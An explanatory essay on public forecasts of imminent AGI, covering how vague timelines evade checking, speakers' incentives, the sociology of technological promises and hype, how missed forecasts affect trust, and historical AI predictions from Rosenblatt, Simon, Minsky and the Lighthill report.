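# Public Forecasts of Imminent AGI: Their Effects on Policy, Investment and Trust, and the Rules Proposed for Making Them

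## What it means to say that AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The heads of the leading AI companies regularly tell the public that it is a few years away, and researchers, journalists and officials repeat, dispute or refine these forecasts. People in the field call an estimate of AGI's arrival date a "timeline".

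Few public timelines are precise enough to check afterwards. In late 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman did not specify a test for such models. A pocket calculator already does things that people cannot, so almost any outcome in 2030 could count as a success. He also gave no probability, and "very surprised" could mean a 5% chance of failure or a 20% one.

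Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that "powerful AI" is likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power. Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" but leaves the fuller definition to a 2024 essay. The condition matters more than the missing definition, because if no such AI exists in mid-2028, Amodei can say that the scaling laws stopped holding, which would not contradict his forecast.

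In August 2026 Altman gave a more exact forecast. He told Time magazine that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), published in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The deadline is specific, but OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Altman has used the term loosely before. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Latent Space usually avoids AGI timelines because its editors find the talk "so ill defined and unaccountable".

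None of the three statements included all four things a listener would need to check it later: a definition of AGI, a probability, a date and a description of what would count as a miss.

### Rival definitions

OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Some forecasters set the bar far higher and require AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects rather than its skills, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists these and several other definitions.

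Some critics would drop the term because its definitions vary so much. In a *Columbia Journalism Review* Q&A (2025), the technology critic Max Read objected that AGI has no widely accepted definition with a measurable component, and that people wrongly picture a single moment when everyone will agree that it has arrived. Six months later, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a measurable definition that scores models on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. No one is obliged to use this definition, however, and company heads mostly do not.

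The best evidence of how much wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey asked one group when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another group about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

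The combined answers gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

The two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ by 69 years, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular cases may have made them more cautious. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work or actual adoption, despite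 the instruction. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away but expected machines to master every task many decades sooner.

Researchers' answers depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Those asked for the year by which they would give a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

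This opinion also dates from 2023. The same researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but OpenAI's system solved one in 2026.

All of these definitions except Karnofsky's concern what AI can do, and the economy can lag well behind that. In an August 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman admitted that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry and had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, including himself. He still opens emails and copies and pastes as he did twenty years ago, although he could use OpenAI's agent, Codex. So an engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great change in employment until 2045 may both be right.

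### Median and mode

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and can honestly summarize that spread as a single date in more than one way. The invented figures below could belong to someone forecasting at the end of 2026.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 12% | 28% |
| 2029 | 9% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
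| 2032–2040 | 24% | 75% |
| after 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

The forecaster's single most likely year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, but the year by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving (the median) is 2031. The median is later because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades after 2027, so the distribution has a long tail only on the later side.

A forecaster could truthfully tell one reporter that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and another that there is an even chance of it arriving by 2031. The 2027 date makes a better headline, but readers will take it to mean that AGI is coming that year, even if the forecaster sees an 84% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2027. If 2027 passed without AGI, that wouldn't prove the forecaster wrong. The outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because measuring calibration,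 the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many forecasts.

### Forecasts, capability claims, goals and warnings

Much of what the public hears about AGI is not a forecast. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is by some date. A capability claim is about what a system can do now, so outsiders can test it if they have access to the system. When Altman told Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon, he mixed a forecast with a claim about unreleased systems that readers could not examine.

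A company goal is what its managers intend to achieve, and they may set it knowing that they will probably fall short. OpenAI aimed to have an AI that could assist researchers as well as an intern by September 2026, and one that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. Neither goal came with a probability, so people who quote the 2028 goal as OpenAI's prediction are adding a claim about likelihood that the company did not make.

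A company's goal can also become a claim about what its models can do. Latent Space reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the company's unreleased Astra model as the AI research intern it had promised. Altman announced at the company's developer conference on September 29 that the goal had been met (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, The Next Web). OpenAI was on time by its own reckoning, but there is no agreed test for an "intern", and OpenAI had set the target and the deadline and chosen who would judge the result.

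A warning is a statement about what could happen unless somebody acts. Warnings are hard to score, because people who heed them may prevent what they describe. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued one in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they urged AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Two days later, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported Altman's promise that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Because the same person can warn and advertise in one week, listeners have to work out which of the two each statement is.

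### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain or lose

The heads of AI companies know the most about unreleased systems and have the most money at stake. Read argued that anyone who tells the public that AGI is coming helps these companies raise funds. He also pointed to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which he said in April 2025 let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. But Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI companies praising the benefits of AI can "come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason why Anthropic had talked mostly about risks. Talking about risks, however, makes regulation more likely.

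Academics risk less money, and a wrong date given in an anonymous survey has few consequences for them. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general skill at forecasting. Professional forecasters have that skill but may lack expertise in AI. Their reputations depend on their accuracy scores, which makes them wary of bold claims, but a question about AGI may take decades to resolve, and until then their answers to it don't affect those scores.

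Campaigners need attention, and alarming claims attract it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their language made a backlash inevitable. He is not neutral, because he heads a company whose products they wanted to restrict, but the backlash he describes also harms careful campaigners.

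Journalists gain a major story and stake their credibility on it. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein told his audience that person after person from AI laboratories and government had come to him to say "It's really about to happen", within two to three years. His guest, Ben Buchanan, had advised President Biden on AI. Read thinks journalists who adopt this framework become part of the industry they cover. Officials such as Buchanan have a stronger case for new powers and budgets if they treat AGI as imminent, but they will look foolish if it doesn't arrive. If they dismiss it, they may leave a government unprepared.

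A speaker's interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they do not determine whether the forecast is right. One of the longer estimates of the time until AGI in public debate in late 2026 came from a Google DeepMind employee.

### Where informed opinion stood in late 2026

By then the argument had shifted toward earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been publicly sceptical, is a good example. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the programme notes of the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field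 by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible.

Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's view. Models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a year later solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts most of this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where laboratories mainly want recipes that measurably work and have needed little new theory, so persistence on well-defined problems may be enough to speed up AI development. He still agrees with the sceptics on a good deal. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because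 current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, doubts that faster AI research would lead to an explosion in progress. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27, 2026. They disagreed chiefly about whether better AI, working with a fixed stock of chips and data, could improve itself efficiently enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

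Erdil's estimate was considered the cautious one, and a 2025 podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nothing slowed development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

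Some of this spread arises because the forecasts have different targets, and full automation of work requires more than automated AI research. But Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question about an explosion, and their probabilities still differed by a factor of at least two and a half. They nonetheless agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

A forecast and its effects are separate matters. For a public AGI timeline to change anything, listeners have to change their beliefs because of it, some of them have to decide differently as a result, and those decisions have to have consequences. Any of these steps can fail. Voters may hear that AGI is two years away and ignore it. An investor may buy chip shares without believing the forecast, because they expect other investors to believe it. A minister who funds an AI institute a month after a bold forecast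 may have acted on the forecast, or on a product released the same week as the forecast.

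## How a public forecast can change what people do

Sociologists were studying how statements about future technology change behaviour long before the current argument about AGI. Their field, the sociology of expectations, starts from the fact that developers of a new technology need money and supporters years before it works, and that promises are the main way to get them. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend looking "at" the future rather than "into" it, which means asking who uses a forecast and for what, rather than whether it will come true.

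### From promise to requirement

The field's central idea, that promises turn into requirements, comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993). Van Lente drew evidence from a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the growth of membrane technology and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle. Someone promises that a loosely described technology will solve a problem. The promise brings a research project funding and some protection. The researchers then have to specify what the technology must do, and they are expected to meet those specifications. Progress supports a new, more definite promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between the promise and the technology may shrink each time, but it doesn't always.

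Promises also crowd out alternatives. Pierre-Benoît Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes how this happens when several technical options compete. Promoters persuade a large audience that one option is best, often by warning that rivals will get there first. Once that option gets funding, it improves through use, learning and economies of scale, while the neglected options stay undeveloped. After some years, the favoured technology seems necessary. Joly's example is agricultural research, where genetically modified crops shut out ecological methods that might also have brought wide benefits.

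The sociologist Robert Merton described the underlying mechanism, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. Even a sound bank can collapse if enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Technology is different because belief can't make an unworkable machine work and can only lead people to fund the attempt to build it.

Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years, is a well-known case of people making a prediction come true. Circuit densities kept to that pace for almost 40 years, which MIT Technology Review's *great expectations* calls by far the most successful example of matching technical progress to past promises. A chipmaker that expected its competitors to keep to the schedule had to spend enough to match them. Joly points out that calling the pattern a "law" made it seem inescapable, although people had created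 it and had to keep spending money to maintain it.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the theory to essays by the heads of AI companies. The paper draws on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) for the idea that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. Company heads are well placed to attract this support because audiences widely accept their authority on what is technically possible. If one of them forecasts AGI by 2028, investors may pay for more data centres and researchers may change fields. A rival who does not believe the date may still speed up for fear of losing investment and researchers.

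It is harder to tell how much difference the promise makes. Investors also back technologies because early results are good, and a case study of a success can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the results. Many promises fail despite generous funding. Borup and Konrad describe "hype-disappointment cycles", in which expectations suddenly lose their power to coordinate people and later grow again, sometimes almost unchanged. Promoters can use a failed promise to argue for a larger budget. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that they blame such failures on too little money, too much legislation or an unprepared society.

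Brown and Michael, who studied the changing hopes for transplanting animal organs into humans, warn that people often redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. Interviews with investors or scientists years later are therefore weak evidence of a forecast's effects, and documents from the time are better.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can prevent what it predicts. If health officials forecast that an epidemic will overwhelm the hospitals, people may stay at home, so that the hospitals cope and the forecast looks wrong. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", now better known as a self-defeating prophecy.

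A warning can change what people do only if they believe it and think they can do something about it. Joly gives climate change as an example of a feared future that shapes present behaviour, and says this happens when people are collectively convinced that changing course is the only way to avoid an unacceptable outcome.

People who believe a technology is dangerous may still build it. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and co-founded OpenAI the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book calling for an end to the race to superintelligence. On its website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they recall telling Altman and Elon Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. A forecast that AGI is three years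 away could likewise persuade one government to restrict AI and another to build it faster.

Forecasters call these effects reflexivity, which Sarma and colleagues also raise in their report on AGI forecasting. Reflexivity lets anyone whose warning doesn't come true claim that the warning prevented the outcome. To support that claim, they would need to show that somebody acted on the warning and that the action was large enough to change the outcome. Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by stating in advance the condition their forecast depends on, for example "a 40% chance by 2030 if no government limits the training of new models".

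### Promises that nobody can check

A promise used to raise money has to stay believable for as long as the money is needed, and a vague promise may last longer. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for the extreme case, a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise in the present, so attention and investment can continue, whereas ordinary hype about a particular product or breakthrough fades when the results disappoint.

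Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise open. Four concern the technology itself:

- conceptual: what AGI is
- application: what people would use it for
- temporal: when it will arrive
- value: how it would make money

The other five concern its consequences:

- governance: who would control it
- economic: what it would do to jobs and prices
- geopolitical: which countries would gain power
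- existential: whether it would save humanity or destroy it
- ethical: what duties its developers have to future generations

Investors can read their own hopes into each gap. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, while researchers still disagreed about what AGI meant. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had set at least $100 billion in profits as a benchmark for AGI. That benchmark is easy to check, but a company could reach it without human-level AI.

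The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper is theoretical and relies on selected statements by AGI's promoters and critics. It claims that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds. It also misdates the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 16, 2023, although the letter appeared in March.

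A larger problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Elsewhere, the paper describes feasibility as controversial and cites two researchers who think language models already amount to AGI. Whether AGI can be built is the main dispute between its promoters and their critics, so calling it infeasible assumes part of what the paper needs to prove. If AGI is feasible, a statement that it will arrive by 2030 is an ordinary forecast that may be right or wrong.

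Some of the paper's own examples can be checked once someone defines AGI. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Because that forecast has a date and a probability, people can score it together with Legg's other forecasts. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, which is harder to score because almost anything could count as a beginning. Amodei's 2024 statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, best fits the description of deep hype, because no arrival date from 2026 onward would contradict it. The concept of deep hype is therefore more useful for testing individual statements than for describing all talk about AGI.

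### Warnings as advertisements

Belsunces Gonçalves counts frightening forecasts as hype too. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had made a similar complaint in 2021, when he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarizes it, "both needs and feeds on hype". Vinsel was writing about critics who accept a company's exaggerated claims because these make the dangers sound worse.

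*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how warnings that assume a technology works can misdirect regulation, using the example of software sold as able to read people's emotions. Campaigners who warn that this software could control crowds or manipulate whole populations concede that it works, which helps the companies selling it. A ban confined to protests would also leave job applicants and criminal suspects exposed to software that may misjudge them. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, and campaigners had to turn lawmakers' attention to harms that were already happening.

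The word now also covers companies and staff who warn about their own products. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Richard Seymour then argued, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), that insiders who talk of extinction are saying their work deserves unprecedented investment. Coxon had denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that it can be both sincere and good marketing. AI companies need enormous investment, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to justify it.

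The charge holds only if talk of danger attracts enough money to outweigh the regulation and public hostility it provokes. Neither writer offers figures on how investors respond. Serazio's study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies may prefer a gentler message for consumers, but investors may react differently.

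The idea that AI could threaten humanity also predates the companies. Katja Grace, who led the researcher surveys described earlier, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that about twenty people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area were already worrying about it in 2009. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. One reader replied that executives obviously hadn't invented the idea to hype their companies but might still be using it that way. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the public-relations theory was "demonstrably false", though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

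The strongest reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a danger is no more or less real because someone profits from describing it. But if a chief executive would issue the same warning whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Listeners then need other evidence, such as independent tests or arguments they can examine themselves.

Some critics of the industry also think that calling doom talk advertising explains too little. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, include this claim among the criticisms they find inadequate at a time when AI is already affecting jobs and visas. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes the same claim but accepts that AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Jones worries that journalists repeat round-number extinction odds without asking for evidence, so the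 public can no longer tell warnings of a real catastrophe from publicity for a coming share sale.

### Why confidence sells

Listeners who cannot judge a forecast often go by how confident the forecaster sounds. This is usually sensible, since people who know more about a subject tend to be surer of their answers, but it also rewards people who sound surer than they should.

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore paid volunteers to guess people's weight from photographs and let them buy advice from competing advisers. Buyers could see how sure each adviser was before choosing. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers, and competition pushed advisers to claim more certainty than their accuracy justified. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confident advisers still had an advantage.

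Confident speakers lose more credibility from their mistakes when listeners can see exactly what they were confident about. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a court case. Participants at first found the more confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about a minor detail, they trusted the one who had admitted being unsure of it more.

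Forecasters can also sound confident while admitting uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave a probability or a range of outcomes. When they chose directly between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. So an AI researcher who says firmly that there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 may lose little credibility by giving a probability.

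These experiments used questions with quick answers, such as a person's weight or the result of a game. AGI forecasts take years to resolve, and many never resolve clearly, so their audiences seldom get the kind of correction that damaged the overconfident witness's credibility. News organisations also influence which forecasters the public hears. Philip Tetlock scored the predictions of 284 political and economic experts over two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that those most in demand were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

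### What a miss does to trust

A calculation with invented figures shows how much credibility a confident forecaster can lose. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is well informed. Confident dates from informed forecasters come true 70% of the time, and those from uninformed forecasters 20%.

Suppose 50 of 100 such forecasters are informed. When their dates pass, 15 of the informed forecasters and 40 of the uninformed ones have missed. Only 15 of the 55 who missed are informed, so a listener who sees a miss should lower the estimated chance that the forecaster is informed from 50% to 27%. A second miss lowers it to 12%.

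Suppose instead that the informed forecasters had given the event a 30% chance and been calibrated, while the event still happened for 20% of the uninformed ones. It would fail to happen for 35 informed forecasters and 40 uninformed ones, and the listener's trust would fall only to 47%.

| Listener's trust that the forecaster is informed | Confident date | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 50% | 50% |
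| After the event happens | 78% | 60% |
| After one miss | 27% | 47% |
| After two misses | 12% | 43% |

Trust in the cautious forecaster would fall below 27% only after eight such events in a row failed to happen. The forecaster's caution protects that trust only if listeners remember the stated probability, which a headline may leave out.

The drop to 12% also assumes that the two misses are separate pieces of evidence. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2026 and then by 2027 may be relying on the same mistaken view of how fast models improve, in which case the second miss adds less evidence. A miss should also reduce trust less when people acted on the warning, because their response may have prevented the event. If the response prevents half of the predicted events, whoever predicted them, one miss should cut trust only to 42%.

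Confidence can still be worth the risk to the speaker. If a confidently predicted date proves correct, trust rises to 78%, compared with 60% for the cautious forecast. The speaker can also gain some of the rewards before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a company that raises money on a three-year forecast may have spent most of it by the time the date passes.

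## Past forecasts that were overstated, and what followed

AI researchers gave the public dates for thinking machines as early as the 1950s, long enough ago to see how their forecasts turned out and what funders did next. Some of the most famous forecasts were more modest than the versions people repeat today, and at least one may not be genuine.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons whose connections change as it learns. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had simulated it on an IBM computer, and after about fifty tries it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Five days later the paper ran a second story under the headline "Electronic 'Brain'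 Teaches Itself" (Smithsonian magazine, *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*). A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, gave three main reasons why other scientists had turned against his work on the perceptron. One was the press coverage, and he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The others were the lack of mathematical rigour in the first reports and a misunderstanding of his aim, which was to model the brain and not to invent a device for artificial intelligence.

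Some of what the reporters wrote came from Rosenblatt himself. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he had claimed that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine that there would soon be a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control".

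None of these claims had a deadline. The Navy had paid for the research in Buffalo since July 1957, and in September 1959, fourteen months after the headlines, it began paying for a second programme in Ithaca. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, funding for neural networks collapsed only after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of the limits of simple versions. Minsky was a leader of the rival symbolic approach, in which researchers programmed computers with explicit rules of logic. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, argues that evidence alone never settles such a controversy and that the winners also need allies and persuasive tactics. The neural network side lost in the late 1960s but reopened the dispute in the late 1980s, and today's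 leading AI models are neural networks.

So the publicity made enemies for Rosenblatt among scientists, but it did not stop the Navy's money.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The audience worked on mathematical methods for managers and military planners. Simon had written the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints:

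- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

Simon told his audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", but warned that successful examples were "still very few". One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another proved theorems in logic, and a third played a fair game of checkers.

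The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* that the one rule for anyone who wanted honour as a prophet was "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell summed up Bellman's charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of within ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though its importance is debatable. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon did not say which critics had to approve. In an email exchange published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again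 in the same position. He was right that computers would play championship chess and prove new theorems, but anyone who planned around his ten-year timeline would have been badly misled.

Funders did not penalise Simon and Newell for their missed forecast. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, but Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell worked, won substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s, after their deadline had passed. In 1975 they shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

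Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It first appeared in 1960, in an essay about whether machines would manage corporations, so the twenty years ended in 1980. People usually date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, marks it as having failed in 1985.

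In the essay, Simon also predicted which jobs people would keep. He reasoned from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do what it is relatively best at, even if another could do everything better. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon applied this principle to the different mental abilities of people and computers. Simon expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face.

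Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. This reading may be too generous. Comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines can do every job, so Simon's list of surviving jobs doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. Haigh also quotes Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

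Simon did not expect economic upheaval. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, he called automation a "bogeyman" and expected average incomes to double between 1986 and 2006, or grow about 3.5% a year (Simon, 1966).

In 1980, no machine could do more than a small part of human work. Yet the AI industry began to boom that year, growing from a few million dollars to billions by 1988.

### Three to eight years

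In November 1970 Life, a mass-market American magazine, published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and estimated 15 years.

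Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach at the institute, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser collected this testimony and checked other parts of the article. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

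Minsky later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years". But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it may not reflect what he thought in 1970. He was certainly optimistic in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Critics can cite that forecast as overstated, since nobody disputes that he made it.

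The wider field was more cautious than Life magazine's coverage suggested. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years.

The eight years ended in 1978 without such a machine. By then ARPA had stopped funding the institute's robot project, but there is no sign that the Life article influenced that decision.

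### Translation and the Lighthill report

The first large funding cut came in machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences, and its promoter Léon Dostert suggested that useful translation might be three to five years away. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA later sponsored a panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review progress. The panel reported in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation projects.

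Dostert's 1954 forecast had failed by then, but the committee had a simpler reason to recommend a change, having found machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. Those findings alone could have led a sponsor to stop funding it, even one who had never heard the forecast.

Forecasts played a more direct part in Britain, where the Science Research Council published a review of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had once promised. He also described letters from respected scientists who thought human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s and superhuman intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such predictions with the field's record. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

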